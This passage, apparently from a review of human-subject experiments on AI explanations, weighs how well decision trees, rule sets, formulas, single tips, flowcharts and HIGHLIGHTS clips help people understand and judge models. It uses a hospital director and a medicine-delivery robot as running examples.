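Only 77% of Slack and colleagues' participants correctly worked out a tree's output, on a task where guessing would give 50%. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, only about 54% could follow it. The 77% is far below the 97.6% in the animal survey, but both the participants and the tasks were very different. Slack and colleagues required only a high-school education, and their trees used meaningless inputs such as "a = −80". The animal survey's computing specialists had studied or worked with technical diagrams, and anyone who reads that an animal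 has feathers can answer "bird" without looking at the tree. A director who knows medicine but has never used a decision tree would probably score somewhere between the two groups.

### New terms, longer rules and repeated conditions

Lage and colleagues studied what kinds of complexity make sets of unordered rules hard to use. Their rules described either the meals imaginary aliens like or the medicines that would cure them, so participants couldn't answer from what they already knew. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said if changing one fact about the alien would alter whether the suggestion was correct.

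One variable in the experiments was the number of new concepts. For the knee model, an analyst might define "frail" as "over 80, or over 70 with a weak heart" and then use the word in several rules. The table shows regression estimates of how many extra seconds each addition required.

| Addition | Range tested | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more item in a rule's recommendation | 2 to 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
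| One more line | 2 to 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | 2 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Each new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Over the full range tested, new concepts added more than 20 seconds and extra lines added 8 or 9 seconds. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues conclude that concepts matter most, then length, then repetition. Ranking concepts first is well supported, but ranking length above repetition depends on the ranges they chose. One repetition added an estimated delay about equal to that of one line, but they tested up to ten lines and only five repetitions.

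The paper's text describes the effect of length as significant only for meals, but its table shows much stronger evidence for medicines. The text may have swapped the two.

The researchers expected named concepts to help because names make the rules shorter. Instead, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules included the full condition each time. Readers may lose time moving back and forth between a rule and a definition. However, each participant saw a definition only briefly, and a director who used the word "frail" every week would soon stop looking it up. If the director will read a document only once, the analyst should probably write out the conditions.

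None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but complicated rules may still be harder to get right than simple ones. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found the rules hard could take longer instead of making mistakes. They also excluded 533 of their 900 recruits, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The results show how much extra time capable readers need, but not how many people can read such rules at all.

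The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering correctly were lower when the question changed a fact than when it asked for a plain prediction. They were about a quarter as high with medicines and under a fifth as high with meals. In the animal survey, accuracy was about ten percentage points lower when people had to say what would change the classification. Slack and colleagues found no such drop for trees, though their participants only had to find the new output after one input changed. A patient who wants to contest a decision needs answers to questions about such changes, so testing only whether people can predict the output may make a summary look clearer than it is.

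Wording and layout can matter as much as size. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to check a statement against a tree, negating the statement slowed them down and caused more errors. This had a larger effect than extra depth, leaves or branches. In a separate task, people compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant one was much easier to understand. The average preference was 2.3 for a diagram over indented text, 1.9 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10, and 1.5 for meaningful names over meaningless ones. These ratings are opinions, and people had already spent most of the survey using the style of diagram they preferred.

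### Deeper trees, slower answers and higher ratings

In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), from Cardiff University and Airbus, tested whether a more detailed tree helps people understand an AI better. They asked 57 psychology students to predict which region a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol and colour intensity. They told the students that an AI could do this almost perfectly and asked them to match its performance. Each group of about 14 students saw either a tree with a depth of one, two or three, or no tree.

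All the students first classified 60 wines, learning after each whether they were right, and then classified 60 more without feedback. The students with trees kept them on screen for all 120 wines, then classified more wines without them. At several points, students rated from 1 to 9 how well they understood the AI and how much they trusted it.

All three trees raised accuracy by similar amounts compared with no tree. Students with the deepest tree took about three times as long per decision as those with the shallowest, and most of the increase came between depths two and three. Ratings of understanding and trust rose with depth.

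Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper trees made the AI's behaviour easier to interpret. The ratings support this, but accuracy was about the same at every depth. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which students concentrated on being right and so differed in speed instead. A tree with one question may also have been enough to classify most of these wines. A harder task might show a benefit from depth, but in this experiment students took three times as long with deeper trees and were not measurably more accurate.

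The ratings could rise without any improvement in understanding. The understanding score averaged seven ratings, which appear to have included how complete and how detailed the tree was. A deeper tree is necessarily more detailed, so part of the increase may have come from students noticing the extra questions. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that students who had worked hard with a deep tree may have convinced themselves that the AI deserved their trust.

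These ratings seem to contradict the animal survey, where people found larger trees harder to understand, but the two studies used different questions. People in the animal survey rated how easy the tree was to read, while students in the Cardiff team's study mainly rated how well they understood the AI and how good the tree was as an explanation. A longer explanation can be harder to read and still leave the reader feeling better informed. If a questionnaire just asks whether people "understand", their answers could therefore favour either a short tree or a long one, depending on how they interpret the question.

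Students who saw a tree of depth one or two trusted the AI less than students who saw no tree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation that is too simple can reduce trust. This finding is tentative because the groups were small and the reported statistical test for trust compares only the groups that had trees. The AI was also almost always right, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a deeper tree would have raised trust just as much in a bad model, in which case the higher ratings would be a cause for concern.

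The paper's second claim is that trees help people learn, even after the trees are taken away. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the trees. By then, the students who had used them had classified 120 wines, while the group without trees had classified only 60 before its final test. The students may have learned something from the trees, since a rule with one question is easy to memorise, but their extra practice makes it hard to say how much the trees contributed.

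It is not unusual for people to rate explanations highly without performing better. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 11 user studies, with about 12,700 participants in total, from a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA. Most users liked the explanations and found them useful, but many of the tasks were so easy that explanations could not improve performance.

### When people can answer without reading the model

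Slack and colleagues also compared trees with *logistic regression* and a neural network with a single hidden layer of three units. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. For the regression and the network, participants filled in the arithmetic step by step.

| Model | Correct output | Correct output after a small change | Both correct |
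|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These results fit the common view that trees are easy to follow and neural networks are not. For small changes, people did no better with the network than by guessing, and some took more than 30 minutes to work through its calculations.

The experiment by Bell and colleagues appears to contradict this, as it found no significant difference between black boxes and supposedly readable models. It involved 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one readable model, either a tree or a linear formula, and one black box. Some of the black boxes came with explanations from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In the schools version, people were best at predicting the output of the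 black box that had no SHAP explanations, only a general overview and a ranking of the features.

The two experiments differ in whether participants could use what they already knew. The inputs in Slack and colleagues' study had no meaning, so participants had to work through the model to find the output. A teacher who sees that a student had poor marks last year can guess that a model will predict failure, whatever kind of model it is. Bell and colleagues' test therefore probably measured, in part, how well the models agreed with common sense.

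They conclude instead that people can know what a model does without knowing how it works, just as someone can use a television without knowing how it produces a picture. This is reasonable for typical cases but less reassuring for a reviewer, who most needs to find the cases where the model does something she wouldn't expect. The lack of a statistically significant difference also doesn't show that the models were equally easy to understand, particularly since each participant answered only one question of each type per model.

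Trees did worst when Bell and colleagues asked people to name the model's most important feature. Of the 76 people who answered for the house-price tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third. With SHAP, 75 of 88 people chose the same feature. Many people who saw a tree picked the feature in its first question or in one of the last questions on a path, even though the instructions told them which features mattered most. The feature in the first question isn't necessarily the most important, because one that appears lower down in several branches can affect the output more. An analyst who wants the director to know which features matter should list them beside the tree.

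Bell and colleagues also argue that too much information confuses people. About a third of the time, participants rated the system they had seen as confusing, and they rated the readable models as more confusing than the black boxes. In the schools version, confused participants predicted the output less well, except with the plain black box. That exception rests on only 14 confused participants. Information overload could explain why confused participants did worse, but people who find such tasks difficult would also be more likely both to report confusion and to answer wrongly.

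### How large a tree people can follow

The evidence supports different limits for different uses. People with training in computing can look up a single case almost perfectly in a tree with up to 11 leaves and paths of up to seven questions. They get about a quarter of their answers wrong when they have to search the whole of a similarly sized tree for an exception. Users in the diabetes study struggled with more than 32 leaves, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted house prices from a model less accurately when the model was longer.

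None of these experiments found a size at which understanding suddenly drops. About a dozen leaves seems a sensible upper limit for a tree that a non-specialist must understand as a whole, but this limit is rough because the experiments tested few sizes between 11 and 32 leaves. It is also hard to meet, and even the smallest surrogate for the credit-risk network far exceeded it. A tree that people use only to look up individual cases can be larger, as long as the common cases need few questions.

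These limits concern whether people can *follow* a tree, but the director also has to *judge* whether its recommendations are good. She can read from the tree what it recommends for a 70-year-old with severe cartilage loss. To decide whether he should have the operation, she also needs facts that the tree doesn't show, such as whether he has a weak heart and whether the predicted benefit of 12 points is real. She could therefore answer every question about the tree correctly and still approve a bad treatment rule.

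Researchers have good reason to keep outside knowledge out of a test of reading, because the results reveal little about the explanation if people can answer from experience, as they probably could in Bell and colleagues' study. But a reviewer relies on this knowledge to judge a model. The physicians who reviewed the diabetes tree questioned its branch about unrelated diagnoses because they knew medicine. A participant who read the tree perfectly but knew no medicine would have followed that branch to the correct leaf and seen nothing wrong. Lage and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research that connects performance on their tasks to performance on real ones, such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

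## Experiments on whether people decide better with a summary or with full detail

To learn whether the director should get the tree or the spreadsheet, researchers would need many directors to review the same model and the same patients. They would randomly assign each director to see the model's recommendations alone, with a summary, or with full detail, and then score the directors' own decisions.

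The closest experiments each omit part of the comparison between a summary and full detail. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) comes nearest. It varied whether people could see a model's formula and how long the formula was, and it scored people's own estimates. But even the long formula had only eight inputs, and the short one was presented as a separate model, not as a summary of the long one. Other experiments compared a short explanation with none, or several short formats with each other, and gave nobody the full detail.

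### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 people online to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. One group had no model, and the other four saw the predictions of a linear model, which is a weighted sum of facts about the apartment. The model used either two facts or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

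The researchers built the two formulas to give the same predictions for the apartments in the main comparison, so any difference between the four groups came from how the model looked. After practising on ten apartments, each person judged twelve new ones. For each apartment, people guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows average errors for the first ten, which were ordinary apartments. The average price was $1.2 million.

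| Group | People | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, weights visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, weights visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, weights hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, weights hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
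| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow the model significantly more closely than people who saw the long formula with hidden weights, and their own estimates were no more accurate. Seeing the model's prediction reduced the average error by about $94,000, while the way the model was presented changed it by at most $16,000.

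The group with the most detail was the least accurate of the four. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 1% of the average price, and the researchers tested for it only after looking at the results. All four groups would have made better decisions on these apartments by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake by the model. The formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the weights valued it at about $1.43 million on average, closer to the model's inflated figure than the average of about $1.3 million from people who couldn't see them. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model made larger errors on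 it than people without one, and the errors were largest when the weights were visible.

This result is surprising because the weight that caused the mistake was on the screen. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

It disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. Here the researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

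weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and ends at $1.1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the formula and people who didn't, and those who saw it were no longer worse at catching the mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the change. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula correctly guessed its inflated price just before making their own estimate, and that number may have pulled their estimate upwards. The weights may also have distracted them from the apartment. In a fourth experiment, 800 people made estimates without first guessing the model's prediction, and half of them saw a warning that the odd apartments were unusual.

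| Apartment | Warning | Average estimate, weights visible | Average estimate, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | no | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 square feet | no | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 square feet | yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights again stayed closer to the bad prediction, so a guess that pulls estimates upwards can't be the whole explanation. The warning removed the gap for the first apartment and roughly halved it for the second, where the remaining $50,000 gap was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that the weights distract people, although the researchers recorded only people's estimates, not where they looked. They suggest warning people about unusual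 cases, asking for their own judgment first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them.

A surgeon who decides about one knee patient at a time is in much the same position as these participants. The director, however, has to look for faults in the rule as a whole, and visible weights can help with that. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their odd apartments partly by reading the formula and noticing that it gave extra bathrooms too much weight. They knew they were looking for a weakness and had time to find one, while their participants were trying to price an apartment.

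Extra detail about the case, rather than the model, can also fail to help. In *Behavioral Problems of Adhering to a Decision Policy* (1973), the psychologist Paul Slovic described an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of past races. They worked first with the 5 facts they considered most useful and later with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence rose. The handicappers had no model to review, so the result bears only on how many facts about a patient the director should see, not on how much of the model to show her.

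### A short rule beside each prediction

Many explanations cover one prediction at a time. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested one such format, the *anchor*. An anchor is a short if-then rule that lists the facts behind a prediction, chosen so that changing the other facts would rarely alter it. For a prediction of high income, an anchor might list that the person is married and has an advanced degree.

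The 300 participants, recruited online, each judged 50 cases. Half decided whether a defendant had reoffended within two years, and the other half decided whether someone's income was above a threshold. Within each half, the researchers assigned 50 participants to work alone, 50 to see the model's prediction and 50 to see the prediction with an anchor. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. The model was right about 69% of the time on reoffending and 84% on income.

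In the income task, people with predictions were more accurate than people without them, whether or not they also had anchors. Adding anchors to the predictions did not change accuracy significantly (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, people working alone were right 63.7% of the time, and neither predictions nor anchors changed that significantly. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but anchors did not significantly affect how often they followed the model.

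Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could easily have concluded that explanations improve decisions. On the income task, the group shown anchors clearly beat the group that worked alone, but the prediction could account for all of that improvement.

They also argue that the experiment was large enough for its null result to be informative, but that is true only for fairly large effects. Individual accuracy varied by around 9 points, so with 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is between 3 and 4 points. The experiment would probably have missed a 2-point gain in accuracy from an anchor, which would mean 80 more correct decisions a year in a hospital with 4,000 patients a year.

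Most participants would have scored higher by accepting every prediction. Of the 200 who saw predictions, only 14 beat the model, and 10 of those saw no anchors. An anchor shows which facts led to a prediction, but someone who knows nothing else about the defendant has little basis for rejecting it.

Results from other experiments vary. Alufaisan and colleagues cite two in which people did better with explanations than with predictions alone, one on judging the fat content of meals from photographs and one on spotting fake hotel reviews. They also cite an experiment on reoffending and loans that found no benefit from explanations, and one on incomes in which people did worse with them.

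On average, explanations have little or no effect on the quality of people's decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of decisions made with AI assistance, which by their count covers 370 studies, about half of them with explanations. It found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Because the average covers many tasks and formats, it can hide benefits in some and harm in others, so it is a reason to test a particular summary rather than assume it will fail.

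### Working out how much an explanation could help

Guo and colleagues propose a calculation for researchers to do before testing an explanation on people. It starts with a list of possible actions, a set of possible truths and a score for each combination. The researchers then compare two ideal decision-makers. One knows only how common each truth is and always takes the same action. The other sees all the facts about each case and uses them as well as possible. The difference between their average scores is the most that anyone could gain from the facts.

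Suppose the operation is the better treatment for 60% of knee patients, so operating on everyone is right 60% of the time. If making perfect use of all the recorded facts would lead to the right choice 90% of the time, an explanation can improve on that by at most 30 percentage points. If perfect use would lead to the right choice only 62% of the time, even the clearest explanation can add at most 2 points.

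This calculation does not include the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the facts and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because she could have worked it out herself. Such an explanation can help only people who don't make full use of the information they have. Nobody does, so the benefit depends on the reader as much as on the explanation. The proof also doesn't account for reading time. An ideal director could read 4,000 rows as easily as four, but a real director needs a summary mainly because she can't read that much so easily.

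The second step is therefore to collect decisions from people who have no explanation and calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do by seeing only those decisions. If surgeons already choose the right treatment for 87% of knee patients, and nobody could improve on that by systematically overriding them, only 3 percentage points are left to gain, compared with 25 if the surgeons were right for 65% of patients.

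The last step is an ordinary randomised experiment that measures how much people's decisions improve with the explanation. Researchers can then compare that improvement with the largest one possible, because a gain of 2 points is a much better result when the maximum was 3 than when it was 25.

The calculation needs the right answer for each case, so for treatments analysts would have to use a randomised trial or estimated effects.

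Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations, their decisions achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive, and the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already captured.

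| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, influential words highlighted | +10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews, two similar reviews shown | +8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews, random words highlighted | +7 points | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews, four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 point | −1 to 2 |
| Beer reviews, four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 points | −3 to 1 |

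They conclude that the method would have predicted the failure on book and beer reviews. This is encouraging, but they knew the results before they did the calculation, and there were only two experiments. The random highlighting contained no information about the model or the review, yet it came with a gain of 7 points, and its interval overlaps the one for genuine highlighting. An explanation can therefore accompany better decisions without containing anything about the right answer, perhaps because it makes people read more carefully. So a lack of new information isn't enough to predict that an explanation will fail. Without a meaningless explanation for comparison, researchers may also credit a summary's content with an effect that any extra material would have had.

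The same reasoning helps explain the results of Alufaisan and colleagues. In predicting reoffending, people working alone were already within about 5 points of the model, so an explanation could add little unless someone could use the same few facts much better than the model did. In predicting income, there was more room for improvement, since 99 of the 100 people shown the model's predictions failed to beat it, but anchors still made no detectable difference. Room for improvement seems to be necessary for an explanation to help, but not sufficient.

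### One rule taken from a learned policy

Results are better when people receive a short piece of advice about what to do. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, built a computer game in which the player runs a kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server. Each of four burgers needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the workers differ in how fast they do each job. The player has to finish in as few time steps as possible, which sometimes means leaving a worker idle until a more suitable job comes up.

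The researchers wanted to give players a single tip of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". To choose it, they needed records of how people play without tips and the value Q*(s, a) of each action, as in VIPER but assuming perfect play afterwards. The algorithm goes through every candidate tip and estimates

gain from a tip = average over recorded games of the sum of [Q*(s, action after the tip) − Q*(s, action the player took)].

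Suppose a tip would have changed three decisions in one recorded game. According to the values, one change would have saved four steps, another would have saved two, and the third would have added one. The tip scores 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 for that game. The algorithm picks the tip with the highest average score.

The formula is approximate because the algorithm scores each tip only on situations that players reached without it, while a player who follows a tip early on will face different situations later. Trying every tip on new players would avoid this problem but would be very expensive. The researchers report that tips did not change the situations much in practice.

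A surrogate tree describes the whole policy, including everything the reader would have done anyway, whereas the tip covers only the one difference between what people do and what the best policy does that worsens their results most. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, the algorithm searches for information that people's own decisions don't already contain.

After collecting games from 355 players, the researchers randomly assigned 2,328 new players to get no tip, the algorithm's tip, the tip that experienced players most often recommended, or a tip from a simpler algorithm. The simpler algorithm was also meant to bring players closer to the best policy, but it counted how often that policy took each action without accounting for how much the action mattered.

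With all three workers present, players who had the algorithm's tip finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average, significantly fewer than any other group. Of these players, 35% achieved the best possible result of 20 steps, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

In a harder version with 1,011 of the players, the chef left after two rounds, and players had four more rounds to adapt. Without the chef, the best possible result was 34 steps. Players with the algorithm's tip averaged 37.1 steps in the last round, again significantly fewer than the other players.

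| How the researchers chose the tip | Tip after the chef left | Players who reached the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected gain | Server should cook twice | 19% |
| Most popular with experienced players | Server should cook once | under 1% |
| Closest imitation of the best policy | Sous-chef should plate twice | under 1% |
| No tip | – | under 1% |

All three tips are equally short, so the difference must come from their content. Experienced players had realized that the server should cook, but they stopped one burger too early. The imitation tip concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and players who received it did worse than players with no tip. A summary chosen because it resembles a policy can therefore be less useful than no summary to someone who has to act on it.

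More people followed the popular but wrong tip than the best one, because the server cooks slowly and players had spent two rounds learning to keep it away from the stove. Compliance with every tip rose as players gained experience. An analyst who judged the tips by how readily people accepted them in the first round would have picked the wrong one.

These are large randomised experiments with a clear result, but they test something narrower than the director's decision. The correct tip was right every time, and players could try it over several rounds and see the result, whereas a surgeon may wait a year to learn how a patient's knee turned out. Players didn't have to decide whether the policy behind the tip was good. No group received the complete policy, so the experiments can't show whether giving people one rule works better than giving them the whole policy.

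### Flowcharts that leave out part of the policy

A flowchart can describe more of a policy than a tip can. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) used reinforcement learning to find near-optimal strategies for problems in which people must gather information before choosing. Someone comparing investments, for instance, could look up the returns, fees and lock-in period of every option, but that takes time. A good strategy might be to check returns first, examine only the most promising options and stop once one is clearly good enough. The policies found by reinforcement learning were too complicated for people to follow.

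Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, turns such a policy into a flowchart in these steps:

1. Run the policy many times and record what it does in each situation.
2. Describe every recorded action by a list of yes-or-no facts, using a vocabulary that the researchers wrote for the problem.
3. Group similar records together.
4. Look for short logical rules that reproduce the recorded actions, trying each permitted length in turn.
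5. Run every candidate rule on new problems and measure the reward it earns. Among the rules that do about equally well, take the one with the fewest distinct conditions.
6. If that rule earns a large enough share of the original policy's reward, draw it as a flowchart. If it doesn't, discard the group of records that is hardest to describe and return to step 4.

Suppose the policy scores 40 points and the analyst wants a rule that scores at least 90% of that. A rule with two conditions scores 37 points, and a rule with four scores 37.5. If the analyst has said that differences under one point don't matter, the algorithm returns the shorter rule.

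The last step lets the algorithm ignore behaviour that is rare or hard to put into words, as long as the reward stays high. This is sensible for people who will follow the flowchart themselves, because they need a good strategy whether or not it reproduces the original policy's quirks. It would be a serious fault for an auditor, because if the policy did something strange in a few situations, the algorithm would probably discard those records first.

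Skirzyński and colleagues tested the flowcharts in four large experiments. In the first three, each with a different class of planning problem, flowcharts significantly improved people's strategies and decisions. In the fourth, flowcharts improved decisions significantly more than training in which people received feedback on their performance and, after each mistake, learned what they should have done. This is a harder test than a comparison with no help, because feedback is a common way to teach people to decide better. It doesn't show how people would do with a longer and more exact description of the same policy.

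### Three formats from a driving assistant that is sometimes wrong

People who get good advice do well just by accepting it, which can make an unhelpful explanation look useful. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, used an assistant that gave bad advice about 30% of the time. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, the assistant recommended a direction and justified it with a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted, or a picture of the road with the important areas coloured in.

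Explanations for wrong recommendations, and only those, mentioned an irrelevant factor such as the weather, and the researchers had trained participants to look for this. They wrote all the explanations by hand, so the experiment compares formats but doesn't test how well a tree extracted from a real model would work. Every participant always had an explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether any format was better than none.

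In the first study, 30 people used each format for several complete journeys.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference | Sentences first, pictures second, trees last |
| Accepting wrong advice | Significantly less often with sentences than with pictures |
| Time to decide | Significantly longer with trees than with either other format |
| Mistakes in a row, as a share of all mistakes | Significantly lower with trees than with either other format |

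Silva and colleagues call sentences the gold standard for this task. Their evidence supports that for preference and for sentences compared with pictures. It is weaker for sentences compared with trees, because they found no significant difference in how often people accepted wrong advice. Trees were slow and unpopular, but people who made a mistake with a tree were less likely to make another straight away. The researchers suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. This doesn't mean that people with trees made fewer mistakes overall.

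The task may also favour sentences, because the word "weather" is quicker to spot in one sentence than among the boxes of a tree. A real model's mistakes aren't marked by a particular word, and a reviewer may need to compare several branches to notice that something is wrong, which a single sentence about a single decision doesn't allow.

People did not always do best with the format they preferred. In a second study, with 60 people, Silva and colleagues tested software that chose the format for each person. One version followed the person's stated preferences. Another balanced preferences against performance, using a neural network to predict which way the person would turn. This version favoured the format the person liked when the network predicted a correct turn, and the format with which that person had made the fewest errors when it predicted a mistake.

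People accepted significantly more wrong advice, and took longer routes, when the software followed only their preferences than when it used the balanced method. This is a reason for a hospital not to choose the format of its treatment summaries by asking directors which one they like. The balanced method did not differ significantly from giving everyone sentences, but with 60 people spread over four such comparisons, there could still be a sizeable difference in either direction.

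## Experiments with summaries of how an agent behaves

Suppose the hospital group also wants a robot to carry medicines between wards. A learned policy decides at every moment whether the robot drives on, turns, waits or goes to its charger, and the medical director has to approve the policy. Researchers call a robot or program that acts this way an *agent*.

A tree is a poor way to explain such a policy. It may need thousands of leaves, as VIPER's tree for the running half-cheetah did. It also shows what the agent does in each situation, but not where a series of actions leads. The director could learn from the tree that the robot turns left whenever a trolley blocks its way, without realising that this can send it round in circles.

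Many researchers summarise an agent's behaviour by showing people selected pieces of it. Saulières distinguishes these summaries from two other ways of explaining a policy, fitting a surrogate and learning a readable policy from the start.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, object to showing people full recordings of an agent because much of a recording may be uninteresting, such as an hour in which a self-driving car sits in traffic, and viewers may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also limits each summary, for example by setting a maximum length or number of scenes. It adds that video clips suit agents whose behaviour is easy to see, such as robots and game players.

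### Clips of the moments with most at stake

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir developed, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. It gives each state s the score

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

As in VIPER, Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its future reward after taking action a in state s. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the HIGHLIGHTS score equals VIPER's weight for the state, but HIGHLIGHTS uses it to pick scenes to show a person.

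The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of the highest-scoring states. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. Each listed state becomes a short clip that includes the steps around it, because a viewer learns little from a single moment. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps, taken from 50 simulated games. To keep clips from overlapping, the algorithm skips the next 50 states after adding one, so it can miss a more important moment soon afterward.

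Suppose the robot faces only four kinds of decision:

| Situation | Decisions per 1,000 | Value of best action | Value of worst action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps in front of the robot | 2 | 95 | 15 | 80 |
| The battery is almost empty | 8 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| A lift door is closing | 40 | 88 | 82 | 6 |
| At a junction, the robot can use the service corridor or cut through a ward | 950 | 86 | 85 | 1 |

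With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS shows the person and the battery, which together make up 1% of the robot's decisions. It leaves out the junction, where the robot cuts through the ward every time to save a few seconds. The reward measures only deliveries, so the patients the robot wakes don't affect it. Even by the agent's own values, the junction matters most overall. Multiplying each situation's score by how often it occurs gives 950 for the junction, 400 for the battery, 240 for the lift and 160 for the person.

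HIGHLIGHTS therefore tends to leave out low-stakes habits, however common they are. It can also miss a dangerous situation if the agent wrongly values all the actions there about equally, because the state then gets a low score. Amir and Amir note that poorly trained agents may fail to identify the states that people consider important. They also warn that the formula may not make sense when there are many possible actions. For example, a car can nearly always swerve into a wall, so nearly every state could get a high score.

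A list of the highest-scoring states may contain five versions of the same scene. To add variety, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. A less important scene can then stay if nothing more important resembles it. The summary would still omit the ward shortcut if people also stepped in front of the robot at that junction, because the near-collision would probably replace the ordinary scene.

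Amir and Amir tested the clips on three agents that play a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. People recruited online saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for choosing the better player. Each of the 40 people in the first experiment saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play, which imitate watching a recording until time runs out.

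The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Clips from the start were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir suspect the best agent took more risks early on, since many people described it as risky.

In a second experiment, 48 people tried to pick the better of two agents using HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips. They were right least often with random clips. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. The other comparisons showed no significant benefit from the added variety in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

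These experiments are good evidence that high-stakes clips are more useful than random clips of the same length. But choosing the better player is an odd test, because anyone who knew the average scores could do it perfectly. Similarly, the director would know the robot's delivery times, so she needs clips to learn about behaviour that no score measures. The experiments didn't test whether clips help with that. No one watched full games either, so we can't tell whether clips are better than complete recordings for someone with time to watch them.

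People in the second experiment chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

Some participants based their choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching one of the agents. A clip doesn't show whether that happens in every game or in one game out of fifty, so Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each scene is. For example, an analyst could label a clip of a near-collision "2 in every 1,000 decisions".

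Separate summaries can also hide the difference between two agents. A second robot that always used the service corridor but otherwise behaved like the first could have the same two clips in its summary. Amir and Amir suggest that someone comparing two agents may learn more from states where the two act differently.

### Examples chosen for a modelled viewer

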